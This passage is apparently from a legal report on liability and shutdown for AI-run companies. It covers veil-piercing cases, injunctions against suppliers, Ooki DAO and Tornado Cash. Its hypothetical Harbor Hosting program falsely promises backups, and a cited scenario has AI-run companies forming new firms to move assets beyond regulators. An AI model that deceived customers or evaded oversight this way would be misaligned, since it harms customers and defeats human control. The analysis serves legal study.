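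Thin capital is harder to use as a ground for piercing the veil than it sounds. States once required a new corporation to start with a minimum sum, but they have reduced it to a token amount or dropped it. According to Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (Texas Law Review, 2010), courts now also consider whether the owner later drained the company. A founder who started Harbor Hosting with $1,000 would have broken no rule, but a judge could still hold that figure against the founder once the company owed $900,000. Delaware's 2026 draft bill would give capital a much larger role in companies that an AI manages.

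### How courts apply the test to LLCs

Courts developed the veil-piercing test for corporations and later had to decide whether it covered LLCs. The question reached the supreme court of Wyoming, the first state to pass an LLC statute, in *Kaycee Land and Livestock v. Flahive* (2002). A ranching partnership had let an oil and gas LLC use the surface of its land and then accused the LLC of contaminating it. The LLC had no assets, and the partnership did not allege fraud. The LLC's managing member, Roger Flahive, argued that the LLC statute protected members and made no exception for piercing.

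The court rejected this argument. It saw no reason "in either law or policy" to treat LLCs differently from corporations, and held that a creditor can pierce an LLC's veil without proving fraud. It added that the factors would not be identical, because many corporate formalities do not apply to LLCs. The trial court had asked only whether piercing was available, so the ruling did not decide whether Flahive had to pay.

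The Wyoming Supreme Court relied on *Kaycee* in 2014 when it made an LLC's sole member pay the LLC's debt. *Wyoming Supreme Court Upholds Decision* (2014) describes a wind-energy LLC that never paid a consultant. The consultant won a judgment of more than $43,000, found that the LLC had no assets, and then successfully sued the corporation that owned it. The commentary calls it "troubling" that the court counted the LLC's tax treatment as a reason to pierce the veil, since a single-owner LLC may choose that treatment for ordinary reasons.

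The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered a much larger dispute in *NetJets Aviation, Inc. v. LHC Communications, LLC* (2008). Laurence Zimmerman was the sole member of LHC, a Delaware LLC that leased a share of a private jet. When LHC ended the lease in July 2000, it owed $340,840 after its deposit was deducted. It stopped operating the next year without paying.

Zimmerman started LHC with no more than $20,100. Over about two and a half years, he put money into it about 60 times and took money out about 60 times, with no written agreements. LHC also spent more than $4.5 million on his personal expenses, including his mortgage, his apartment and the debts in his brokerage accounts. In the year it failed to pay for the jet, it bought him a Bentley for $350,211, slightly more than the whole debt.

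The trial judge agreed that Zimmerman and LHC had operated as one, but dismissed the claim because nothing showed that he had formed LHC to cheat its creditors. The appeals court held that a creditor has to prove only that the owner used the company unfairly, not that he created it for a bad purpose, and that the same evidence can support both parts of the test. It also gave less weight to formalities than it would for a corporation, because Delaware requires so few of an LLC. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether Zimmerman was liable.

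Under the *NetJets* opinion, the injustice must be something more than the unpaid debt, since otherwise every unpaid creditor would meet the second part of the test. Harbor Hosting's customers therefore need to show more than their lost files and the $900,000.

A company run by software may also do unusually well on the first part of the test. Zimmerman made every financial decision at LHC himself, whereas an owner who leaves Harbor Hosting to its program makes almost none. The program can keep complete records and never mix the owner's money with the company's. By the usual factors, this owner seems more separate from the business than most small-company owners. A customer could argue that the power to overrule the program is control enough, but the owners who lost or nearly lost these cases had used their control. The customer would have a better argument if the company had too little capital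 or if the owner took profits while the program was losing files.

### How often piercing succeeds

Thompson collected the reported decisions on piercing through 1985 and found that courts had pierced in 636 of 1,583 cases, or 40.18 percent. The rate changed little from decade to decade. Only nine of the cases involved a public corporation, and courts pierced in none of them. Oh used a broader search that ran through 2006 and found a rate of 48.51 percent across 2,908 cases.

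Studies that use other methods find different rates. FBT Gibbons' *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor* cites a study by law professor John Matheson that found a rate of 31.86 percent for cases from 1990 to early 2008. The law itself seems to have changed little. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, by Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, examines 30 years of cases with the Great Recession in mind and sums up its results with the saying that the more things change, the more they stay the same.

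These rates count only disputes that ended in a written decision, so they don't measure a typical creditor's chance of being paid. Both sides have good reason to settle if they can see who will win. The remaining cases are the close ones, and a well-known theory predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of them whether the rule is strict or generous. Oh's figure is close to half, and he excluded cases that ended before trial.

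Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, tried to avoid this problem by starting from complaints filed in federal court between 2000 and 2005 and tracking each one. They note that as few as 3 percent of federal trial judges' decisions come with an opinion that researchers can easily find. Oh reports that 66 percent of the cases in Boyd and Hoffman's study settled. At that rate, at most 34 of every 100 creditors who file get a ruling. Even if judges pierced the veil in half of those cases, only 17 creditors would win a judgment against an owner, although many of the 66 who settled might have received something.

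Oh also left out cases brought only against LLCs, so his overall rate is a rough guide at best for Harbor Hosting. The patterns within the studies are more useful:

- Courts pierced against individual owners in 51.69 percent of Oh's cases and against corporate owners in 41.17 percent. Thompson found a gap in the same direction.
- Claims that involve fraud succeed most often, according to Oh.
- Boyd and Hoffman found that companies with few employees are more likely to lose on piercing motions than companies with many. Harbor Hosting has no employees at all.
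- Thompson found that courts pierced more often for contract claims than for injuries and other wrongs. Oh, with more cases and finer categories, found the reverse.

*Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?* (Gevurtz, 2025) examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld piercing and found that deception of creditors or siphoning of company funds could justify around three-quarters of them. If this is right, Harbor Hosting's customers should look for evidence of deception or siphoned funds.

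If the program falsely told customers that it kept backups, the company would have deceived them, but the owner might never have seen the message. A judge would face the new problem of deciding whether that deception counts against an owner who chose not to monitor the program. Siphoning is easier to prove, because bank records would show who received the money.

A sole owner can avoid personal liability even when the company's creditor has suffered a real injury. Allen Matkins' *Nevada Supreme Court Clarifies Alter Ego Liability Of LLC Members* describes a woman who tripped over a sprinkler box on land owned by a single-member LLC. A trial court held the member liable as the LLC's alter ego, but Nevada's supreme court reversed that finding in 2024 because the evidence did not support it.

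### Reaching a controller who is not a member

A founder who has resigned is no longer an owner, so customers would first have to persuade a court to pierce the veil against a non-owner. New York law allows this in some cases. The leading example is *Freeman v. Complex Computing*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1997.

Columbia University would not license Jason Glazier's software to a company that he owned or ran, so an acquaintance became the sole shareholder of Complex Computing. Glazier was officially its scientific advisor, but he controlled its bank account and had an option to buy all of its shares for $2,000. When a man who had agreed to sell the software claimed unpaid commissions, the court held that Glazier could be liable as an "equitable owner", someone who controls a company as an owner would without formally owning it. But it sent the case back because the trial judge had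 not decided whether Glazier used his control to commit a wrong.

Florida courts are stricter and generally do not pierce the veil against people who are not shareholders (Miller, 2022, *Miscellaneous Recent (Non-Delaware) Partnership and LLC Cases*). In a 2021 case, a creditor wanted to collect Chittranjan Thakkar's debts from an LLC in which he had never held a controlling interest. The bankruptcy judge let the claim continue because he expected Florida's supreme court to make an exception for families, and the creditor had evidence that Thakkar and his sons treated the LLC as a family company.

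Both cases concern people who kept the benefits of ownership while avoiding formal ownership, much like Jon Brooks in the Las Vegas golf-course case. A founder who only pretended to leave Harbor Hosting would fit this pattern, but not one who really left.

### Sister companies and reverse piercing

An owner can also divide one business among several companies, so that each holds few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966, a taxi had hit a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to a corporation that owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000 for each. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such corporations.

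The court separated two claims that the pedestrian had combined. If the ten corporations were really a single business, he might be able to collect from all of them. To collect from Carlton personally, he had to show that Carlton was running the business as his own and ignoring the corporations. His complaint did not allege that, so the court dismissed the claim against Carlton but allowed him to try again. It also held that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

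Someone who follows Meow's advice and forms a separate LLC for each agent would own something much like Carlton's fleet. A creditor of one LLC may have to pierce up to the parent company and then back down to reach a sister LLC. Oh calls this triangular piercing. The second step requires reverse piercing, in which a company pays its owner's debts.

In 2018, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit allowed reverse piercing against Randy Coley's LLCs, predicting that Delaware's courts would accept it. The Delaware Court of Chancery did so in *Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies* (2021). Former shareholders of SourceHOV had won a judgment for the value of their shares, and they alleged that its new parent, Exela, was routing money from SourceHOV's subsidiaries around SourceHOV so that it could not pay. The court let them pursue both Exela and the subsidiaries, but warned that reverse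 piercing should be rare because it can take money from innocent people who also own or lend to the company.

A California appeals court decided part of a case on that concern in the same year. Bernd Schaefers owed a $3.825 million fraud judgment and had written to his accountant that he meant to make it as hard as possible to collect. According to Miller, the court accepted that he had used an LLC's bank account as his own and lived rent-free on its land. But his wife, from whom he had separated years earlier, owned half of the LLC. The court sent the case back to the trial court to determine whether she was innocent and whether adding the LLC to the judgment would harm her.

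### Who would pay Harbor Hosting's customers

The customers' chances of reaching a human owner depend on what that owner did. An owner who invested $100,000, left the profits in the company and let the program work would probably lose only the investment. If the owner instead took out $250,000 while customers were complaining about missing files, the customers would have evidence of siphoning, and the case would start to resemble *NetJets*. A court that pierced the veil could order the owner to pay the whole $600,000, not just the $250,000. If the owner is a company, the customers' odds are probably lower, and a win might lead only to another company with little money.

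An LLC with vetogates has members, but they are poor targets for veil-piercing. Thompson found that piercing becomes less likely as the number of owners rises. A thousand strangers who each accepted a small payment to join have not dominated the company or taken anything from it.

If the founder has resigned from Harbor Hosting, leaving it with no members, and has kept no control or profits, unity of interest is missing at the time of the harm. The customers might argue that the founder acted unjustly by creating a company with no owner, little capital and nobody responsible for it. *NetJets* helps them slightly, because under it a court can consider how someone used the company as well as why it exists. But their argument addresses only injustice, the second part of the test. Evidence from before the resignation, such as proof that the founder emptied the company's account before leaving,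 would help them more.

**A ring.** Piercing Harbor Hosting's veil leads to its only member, the second LLC, which could be worthwhile if the program has moved money there. Unity of interest should be easy to prove, since one program runs both companies from the same servers. The court in *NetJets* also noted that companies with a common owner come close to declaring themselves identical if they skip formalities when they contract with each other. But software can draft proper contracts between the two at almost no cost. The ring has no innocent human owner to protect, although the second LLC may have its own creditors who would object.

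Once the second LLC's money is gone, creditors who trace its ownership get only as far as Harbor Hosting. The program may also have formed more companies by then. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, describes a scenario by the researchers Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre in which a group of AI-run companies responds to regulators by moving assets to sister companies and forming new companies to hold them. Creditors would have to prove their case against each new company after the money had already moved there.

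| Structure | Whom piercing could reach | Main obstacle | Prospects for the $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-owned LLC | The owner | An owner who left the program alone may look properly separate from the company | Fair if the owner took money out or misled customers; otherwise poor |
| Memberless LLC | The founder, as an equitable owner | The founder no longer controls the company or profits from it | Poor, unless the founder only pretended to leave |
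| Ring-owned LLCs | The other LLC | The other LLC may be empty, and its only owner is Harbor Hosting | Limited to whatever the other LLC holds |

The program made the decisions in all three structures, but no court can order it to pay, because it is not a legal person. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) argues that making AI systems legal persons would not help. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" when the car owns nothing. Chesterman warns that engineers could program autonomy into a system and then disclaim control of it, much as owners now use companies to avoid liability.

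### Liability that needs no piercing

Limited liability does not cover a person's own wrongs. In *Abolishing LLC Veil Piercing* (2005), the law professor Stephen Bainbridge argued that courts should stop piercing LLC veils and instead ask whether the member did anything that justifies direct liability. His proposal suits software-run companies better than the alter ego test does, because it depends on what a person did, not on whether they own the company today. A founder could therefore still be liable for releasing the program after resigning as a member.

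The usual claim would be negligence. Harbor Hosting's customers would have to show that the founder owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused their loss. They might prove that the founder launched the program without testing whether it could restore a deleted file. They could also bring the claim against a hired programmer or, in principle, the company that supplies the AI model, which has far more money than the others. But a supplier that sells the same model to thousands of businesses could reply that it did not choose how Harbor Hosting stored files.

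A negligence claim over lost files is difficult because many courts refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial and a contract already covers the subject. They expect customers to rely on their contract, which here is with the empty company. Negligence claims are much stronger for physical harm. If the program ran delivery drones and one injured a pedestrian, the founder could not rely on that rule.

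Agency law offers another route, since it makes people answerable for a legal agent who acts on their behalf and under their control. The program cannot be a legal agent because it is not a person. Chesterman writes that the law treats an algorithm as an extension of whoever uses it, just as a slip of the pen binds the writer. At Harbor Hosting the user is the company, so the company would be liable, and its account is empty. The customers could argue instead that the company was itself the founder's legal agent. Cardozo accepted in 1926 that a parent company can control a subsidiary so completely that the subsidiary becomes its legal agent. The argument would work against a founder who still runs the company from behind the scenes, but not against one who has given up control.

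Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a founder, developer or other defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Markovic notes that this already covers part of what Hoel and Aguirre want, a responsible human for every company.

AB 316 matters most for a memberless LLC. A founder who wrote or adapted the program still counts as someone who "developed" or "modified" it, even after resigning, and the law applies regardless of who owns Harbor Hosting. It removes what would otherwise be the founder's most natural defense, that the program made its own decisions after the founder had left. But the law creates no new claim. Customers still have to prove carelessness and a link to their loss, and the founder can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the program did. A court outside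 California may not apply the law.

### How liability can lead an owner to stop the program

Liability affects the program mostly by making the owner fear the next judgment. Suppose Harbor Hosting's program has a 10 percent chance each year of causing another $600,000 loss that the company cannot cover. If the owner were certain to pay, the expected cost would be 0.10 × $600,000, or $60,000 a year. If courts would pierce the veil only one time in three, the expected cost would fall to $20,000. An owner who earns $40,000 a year from the company would switch the program off in the first case and keep it running in the second.

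These numbers are invented, but they show why an uncertain remedy is a weak deterrent even when the sums are large. Insurance could weaken the deterrent further if the premium did not reflect how the program behaves. Insurance could also strengthen the deterrent, because an insurer might refuse to cover the company unless a human can stop the program.

Fear of veil-piercing can also lead an owner to make the program harder to stop. Courts look for control and for money taken out of the company, so an owner can reduce the risk by interfering less, adding members or leaving altogether, and each of these steps weakens the owner's ability to stop the program. Direct liability is less likely to have this effect, because a developer who walks away is still liable for careless work and can no longer prevent more harm. A well-advised founder would therefore keep a way to switch the program off and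 use it when complaints began to arrive.

In a memberless or ring-owned company, the founder may have given up that power years before anyone was harmed. The remaining parties with something to lose are then Harbor Hosting's suppliers, the data center and the AI company. They do not own the business and probably would not have to pay its debts. But if customers started naming them in lawsuits, either could decide that the monthly fees were not worth the trouble and stop serving Harbor Hosting.

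## From a court order to a stopped program

Harbor Hosting's suppliers could also cut it off because a court orders them to or because their contracts allow it. Cutting it off would probably do more to stop the program than ending the company.

### Why a program can outlast its company

A state's register of companies has no technical link to a company's servers, so the program on Harbor Hosting's rented machines keeps running when Delaware cancels the company's certificate. Dissolution changes even less, because the company's contracts normally remain in force. Harbor Hosting must still pay the data center, which must still provide the servers.

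The data center may not learn of a cancellation. Delaware does not notify a company's suppliers, and as long as the fees arrive, nothing in the data center's records would look unusual.

### What an agent has to buy

A commercial agent needs computing power, an AI model, network access and a way to pay. At Harbor Hosting, businesses run by people supply all four.

| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | What happens if the supplier stops |
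|---|---|---|
| Computing | The data-center business | The program stops at once, and customers' files go offline |
| An AI model | The company that runs the model | Decisions that need judgment stop, but routine billing may continue |
| Network access | An internet provider, and the registrar that manages the company's web address | Without the web address, customers can't find the site, but the program keeps running |
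| Payment | The bank, and any exchange that turns cryptocurrency into dollars | The servers run until a bill goes unpaid |

These suppliers have managers who can read a court order and assets that a court can take if they ignore it, while a memberless LLC has assets but no managers to read the order.

### Whom an injunction binds

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. If a person disobeys one, a judge can hold them in contempt of court and fine or jail them until they comply.

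Harbor Hosting's customers would first need grounds for an injunction. Their lost files are a past harm, for which courts normally award money. An injunction requires a continuing or threatened harm, such as the company still promising backups that its program does not make. Customers also usually can't get a court to freeze the company's money before judgment. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that federal courts generally lack that power when a creditor claims only money and has no lien on the assets. An attorney general would often have an easier case, because consumer-protection statutes commonly authorize injunctions against deceptive businesses.

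Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds only the parties, their officers, legal agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. Each must have actual notice of the order to be bound.

The only party at Harbor Hosting is the LLC, which has no officers or employees and perhaps no attorney. A fine for contempt would come out of the same $500,000 that the customers want, so the injunction will do little unless the suppliers count as in active concert with the company.

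Courts disagree about when a supplier is in active concert with someone who violates an injunction. In 2015, a federal judge in New York considered this question for CloudFlare, an internet company whose services helped visitors reach copycat versions of Grooveshark, a music site that a court had already shut down. According to LexPlug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach*, a supplier is in active concert if it knows about an injunction and its services directly help someone violate it, even if the services are automated or the supplier has no wish to help.

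Other judges in New York have been more cautious. The law firm Steptoe describes a company that won an injunction against a rival's movie-style light box and then told shops to stop selling it. The judge said the injunction did not apply to the shops, because the company had offered no evidence that they were in active concert with its rival. In a ruling reproduced in Counsel Stack's *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1*, a judge removed service providers from a proposed injunction. He reasoned that any provider in active concert with the defendants was bound whether or not the order named it, and that naming the others would bind them without a hearing.

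Banks can be particularly hard to hold in contempt. In *Next Investments, LLC v. Bank of China* (2021), Nike had won orders restraining the assets of sellers of counterfeit goods, and banks held some of the money. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld a refusal to punish the banks. Nobody had tried to enforce the orders against them before asking for contempt, and there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether their activities amounted to active concert with the sellers and whether the orders reached accounts at foreign branches.

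A data center that kept running Harbor Hosting's program after receiving the injunction would look more like CloudFlare than like the light-box shops, since the program could not break the order without the data center's machines. The AI company would be in a similar position if its model was writing the false promises. But neither company is likely to be in contempt if the order leaves its duties unclear. The customers would do better to send each supplier the order and, if a supplier refused to act, ask the judge to hear its side and decide what it must do. They could also make the supplier a party by suing it, but they would need a legal claim against it.

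### Seizures and terms of service

Governments can also seize property connected to a crime, including bank accounts and web addresses. When federal authorities seize an address ending in ".com", the American company that manages those addresses can redirect visitors to an official notice. Federal authorities seized Backpage's address this way in April 2018, seven months before Delaware's attorney general sued to cancel its LLCs. Seizing Harbor Hosting's address would keep most new customers away, but the program would still be running on its rented servers.

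A supplier can act without a court order. Hosting and AI companies commonly forbid illegal or deceptive uses in their terms of service and reserve the right to suspend accounts. A data center that believed the customers' complaints could switch off Harbor Hosting's servers the same afternoon, whereas Delaware took 13 months to end Manafort's companies even though no one opposed it.

This speed depends on the supplier's willingness to act. A data center may not know what a customer's program does, and it loses revenue if it drops the customer. It may also suspend an honest business by mistake, or breach its contract if the terms don't allow the suspension. If creditors have already filed a bankruptcy petition against Harbor Hosting, the automatic stay could delay the shutdown.

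### Ooki DAO

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, tried several of these methods in a lawsuit against Ooki DAO. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that coordinates through software on a blockchain, usually by letting holders of its digital tokens vote.

Ooki DAO began with an ordinary LLC, bZeroX, LLC, which from 2019 ran a platform on the Ethereum blockchain where users put up collateral to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The company held administrator keys that let it change the platform's code, pause trading and move users' funds. In August 2021, its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, transferred the keys to the DAO, whose token holders then voted on how to use them. The CFTC alleged that the founders expected this to put the platform beyond regulators' reach.

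The platform worked the same way after the LLC gave up control. In that respect, the transfer resembles the last of Bayern's four steps, though here people could still vote to change or pause the software.

On September 22, 2022, the CFTC sued the DAO. *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO, With Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* (Gray, 2023) reports that the CFTC also settled with bZeroX and the two founders for $250,000. The DAO had no street address, no officers and nobody authorized to accept legal papers, so the CFTC asked to deliver them through the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Token holders discussed the case on the forum and held an informal vote on how to respond.

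Four outside groups, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, challenged this method. Some argued that the DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected these arguments in his *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022). He reasoned that the token holders were people who controlled the platform through the keys, and that they together formed an unincorporated association, a group that can be sued under a shared name without registering as a company. The platform was allegedly breaking federal law, he wrote, and "someone must be responsible". When he learned that Bean and Kistner still held tokens, he had the CFTC serve them as well.

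The ruling should make it easier to serve an AI agent's company whose registered agent has resigned, since a judge could allow service through the company's own website. But Orrick's reasoning about associations requires at least two people. Harbor Hosting doesn't need that reasoning while the LLC exists, because it can sue the LLC itself. Once the state cancels a memberless LLC, its program has no voters who could make up an association. A plaintiff could then have more trouble finding a defendant than before the cancellation.

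#### The judgment

Nobody appeared for the DAO. Orrick called this a "strategic decision", but *Ooki DAO Default Judgment*, from the law firm Kramer Levin, gives a more convincing explanation, which is that anyone who came forward would have paid for the defense and exposed themselves to the whole penalty, for the benefit of every other token holder.

Because the DAO had defaulted, Orrick accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true. He found three violations in the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023). The DAO had traded outside a registered exchange, acted as an unregistered broker, and failed to check customers' identities. The law allowed a penalty of $214,514 for each violation, so the total was $643,542.

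The CFTC also wanted the website taken down, which the outside groups opposed. Orrick agreed with the CFTC because the public reached the platform through the website, and removing it "may be the only way" to give the injunction any effect.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) bans the DAO from the trading at issue and orders it to remove the webpages that offered that trading. Any web host or domain registrar in the United States that serves the DAO's trading sites and has actual notice of the order must also remove the pages it controls, preserve documents related to the website, and tell the CFTC about any other sites run for the DAO.

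This order went further than the judge in the McGraw Hill case was willing to go, because it directly instructed suppliers that were not parties. In his written reasons, Orrick considered whether the DAO had fair warning that it might lose its website. He did not discuss whether Rule 65 let him bind the hosts, and no host took part in the hearing. A supplier could still have an argument that the rule does not allow such an order, so the case is weaker support for orders against Harbor Hosting's data center than it first appears.

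#### After the judgment

The CFTC (2023) called the outcome a "sweeping victory". The judgment contains no general order to close down, although some news reports said the court had ordered the DAO to cease all operations. Nor does it require anyone to disable the platform's code on the blockchain. The token holders could have voted to pause trading to comply. If they refused, the suppliers named in the order could remove only the website. Kramer Levin notes that skilled users could still reach the platform with other software, and that cutting them off on the blockchain might be impossible in practice.

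Collecting the penalty was also uncertain. According to an unverified website, the DAO's treasury held more than $3 million, but Kramer Levin thought the people who held its keys were probably outside the United States and would not hand over the money. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* reports that the judgment did not make any member personally liable.

### Tornado Cash and code that nobody can change

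With Tornado Cash, the government faced software that no owner or supplier could switch off. Tornado Cash is a "mixer" on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, into a pool with other people's deposits and receives a secret key. The user can later use the key from a different account to withdraw the same amount, so an observer cannot easily match the withdrawal to the deposit.

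The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run when a user sends them a request. Their developers could originally change them, but in 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed that ability, leaving at least twenty contracts that nobody can alter or delete.

In August 2022, the U.S. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. That made it illegal for Americans to deal with its smart contracts. Six users sued. A trial judge sided with the Treasury, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in November 2024.

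The sanctions statute lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett (2024) wrote for the court in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that property must be capable of being owned. Owners can normally keep others from using what they own, but nobody can keep anyone from using the unchangeable pools. Even the hackers could withdraw their money while the sanctions were in force.

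OFAC's definition of property includes contracts and services, and Willett considered both. He reasoned that a contract needs at least two parties, and a user of these pools deals only with software. He also reasoned that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools were tools that others used to provide one. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can restock, move or "unplug" it, which Tornado Cash's developers could no longer do with the pools.

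He acknowledged that this left harmful technology outside the Treasury's power and said Congress would have to change the statute. On March 21, 2025, the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list.

The decision interprets only one sanctions statute and applies only to the unchangeable contracts. Developers can disconnect contracts they still control, and Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that contracts built to accept upgrades may remain subject to sanctions. The ruling also did not protect people from criminal charges. Prosecutors had already charged two of the developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with money laundering offenses.

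### How an agent differs from a fixed smart contract

Many independent computers around the world maintain Ethereum and run any code stored on it, including Tornado Cash's pools. The user pays the fee for each transaction, either directly or by repaying an intermediary. The pools therefore have no hosting bill that could go unpaid and no hosting account that a supplier could close.

Harbor Hosting's program is much closer to the vending machine. It runs on servers that belong to a data center, which can unplug them. The LLC owns the copyright in the code and has a contract for the servers, and both are ordinary property under Willett's test. Even if the founder has left and the LLC has no members, an identifiable company still owns the program and other identifiable companies keep it running.

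A fixed contract runs when it receives a request and applies the same rules every time, which takes very little computing. An agent has to interpret new situations, so it uses a large AI model on specialized chips. Running such a model inside an Ethereum contract would be impractically expensive. An agent could still use a fixed contract, for example to hold money that a court might then be unable to reach, but it would need a server to make decisions.

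Ooki DAO falls between the two. Its trading code ran on Ethereum, but people held keys that let them change it, and most users came through an ordinary website. The court could order hosts to remove the website, but no host could switch off the trading code. Harbor Hosting's program and website both depend on commercial hosts, so similar orders would affect it much more.

### Harbor Hosting on a commercial model

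Suppose Harbor Hosting has no members and its program keeps signing up customers with false promises about backups. An attorney general wins an injunction against the deception and sends copies to the registered agent, the data center and the AI company.

The AI company should be able to find Harbor Hosting among its thousands of customers by the name on the account. It probably has little reason to fight the injunction for one small customer. Once it closes the account, the program can no longer make decisions that require judgment. But simpler code on the rented servers could keep accepting sign-ups and charging monthly fees, so customers would be paying a company that cannot answer their complaints. The program might also open an account with a rival AI company, which would have no duty under the injunction until it received notice.

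The data center can stop the whole program at once, but a careless shutdown would cause new harm because its servers hold customers' surviving files and possibly the only copy of the cryptocurrency key. A better order would require the data center to stop the program, preserve the disks and let customers retrieve their files. The Ooki judgment's requirement that hosts preserve documents is a small precedent for this.

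The remaining suppliers could help, but more slowly. If the bank froze the account, Harbor Hosting might miss its next server payment, unless the data center accepted cryptocurrency. If the registrar disabled the web address, the deception would mostly stop, because new customers would no longer find the site. An attorney general who cared mainly about protecting the public might accept that result even if the program kept running.

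### Harbor Hosting on an open-weight model

Developers publish open-weight models for anyone to download and run. If Harbor Hosting ran one on its rented servers, it would no longer need the AI company. The model's developer would have no account to close and could not withdraw the downloaded copy. The developer could sue if Harbor Hosting broke the license, but a court win would give it another order against the LLC and would not disable the model.

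In this respect an open-weight model resembles Tornado Cash's pools, because its creator cannot take it back. But the downloaded model still needs a computer to run on. Harbor Hosting would have to rent more powerful chips than before, so it would depend even more on its data center. The data center could still stop the program as quickly as under the commercial model.

The choice of model matters most if the data center does not cooperate. If the agent uses a commercial model, an attorney general can also turn to the model's provider, which can disable much of the agent, but with an open-weight model everything may depend on one host. If that host is abroad, an American judge may have no practical way to make it obey. The Ooki order covered only web hosting and domain registration in the United States. Software can also run in several places at once, so stopping one server may leave other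 copies running.

Harbor Hosting could buy its own machines instead, as in Bayern's third step. No data center could then cancel its contract, but the machines would be company property, and a creditor with a judgment could have them seized. They would also need electricity, an internet connection and a building, which other businesses usually supply.

Under either model, a supplier can stop the program without anyone dissolving the LLC. A data center can close the company's account even if the company has paid its taxes and is in good standing. Dissolving the company does not close the account, but it gives the supplier a clearer reason to act, since a public record of dissolution is easier to rely on than a disputed complaint. Dissolution can also put a human in charge. A receiver or trustee who takes over Harbor Hosting becomes the data center's customer and can ask it to switch off the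 servers, without having to prove that the data center was in active concert with anyone.

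## Where the comparison with human-run firms fails

Human owners also abandon indebted companies and start new ones. Most remedies target the person who does this, because the old company usually has no assets left by the time anyone sues. A company run by software may have no such person.

### Phoenix companies

A phoenix company is a new firm that carries on the business of a liquidated one. A builder whose company owes tax and wages might sell its vans and tools to a second company for very little, liquidate the first and keep working for the same customers. The creditors still have claims, but only against a company that owns almost nothing. Buying back a failed business at a fair price is legal and can save jobs, but regulators object when the owners take the assets cheaply to avoid paying creditors.

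In 2018, the accounting firm PwC estimated for the Australian Taxation Office and two other agencies that illegal phoenix activity had directly cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in the 2015–16 financial year. The government lost about A$1.66 billion of that, and unpaid suppliers lost most of the rest. In the United Kingdom, the National Audit Office reported in 2024 that the tax authority blamed phoenix companies for about £500 million of the tax debts it lost in 2022–23.

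British courts can disqualify a director for 2 to 15 years. For five years after a company goes into insolvent liquidation, its directors generally may not run another under a similar name. Breaking that rule is a crime, and it makes the director personally liable for the new company's debts. Australia's company regulator can ban someone from running companies for up to five years if two of their companies fail with unpaid debts within seven years. Australian directors also need a permanent identification number, which they keep from one company to the next.

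Enforcement is patchy even against human directors. According to the same audit, the Insolvency Service disqualified 6,274 British directors over six years, only seven of them for phoenixing.

A 2020 Australian law comes closest to covering Harbor Hosting's situation. It lets liquidators recover property that a company gave away to defeat its creditors, and it makes a last director's resignation ineffective unless the winding-up has begun. An American version of the resignation rule that applied to LLC members would stop a founder from taking Bayern's fourth step.

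The United States has no general system for banning people from running small companies. Creditors rely on fraudulent-transfer law and on successor liability, under which a court can make the buyer of a business pay the seller's debts if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller. Courts usually check whether the two companies have the same owners and managers. If Harbor Hosting sold its customer list to a new memberless LLC, neither company would have owners to compare, though a judge would almost certainly notice that the same program ran both.

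Australia's director identification number works because a person has one legal identity and can't lose a record of failures by changing companies. A program can run a new company with no record of earlier failures, and a copy can do so while the original is still dealing with the old company's creditors.

### Moving to another legal system

LoPucki's larger worry is that a company can leave the legal system that is trying to regulate it. Under the internal affairs rule, a company's home state governs the relations among the company, its owners and its managers. Courts justify the rule by saying that a company would otherwise face conflicting demands. If Ohio and Delaware each had their own rules on how members vote, a company doing business in both states could not follow both sets of rules.

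LoPucki finds the word "internal" misleading. The home state's law also determines who may form a company, what the founders must disclose, and whether any human has to take part in running it. These rules matter a great deal to outsiders such as Harbor Hosting's customers, who had no say in where the company was formed.

He describes four ways for a company to change its home. None of them requires it to move a server or a bank account.

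| Method | How it works | What happens to the debts |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of assets | The company forms a second company in the new place, transfers its property there and dissolves | They stay with the old company, unless a court treats the sale as a merger |
| Merger | The company merges into one in the new place | The surviving company takes them on |
| Conversion | The company changes its registration and continues as the same company | They stay with the company |
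| Domestication | Delaware or Nevada accepts a non-US company, which can also keep its existence under foreign law | They stay with the company |

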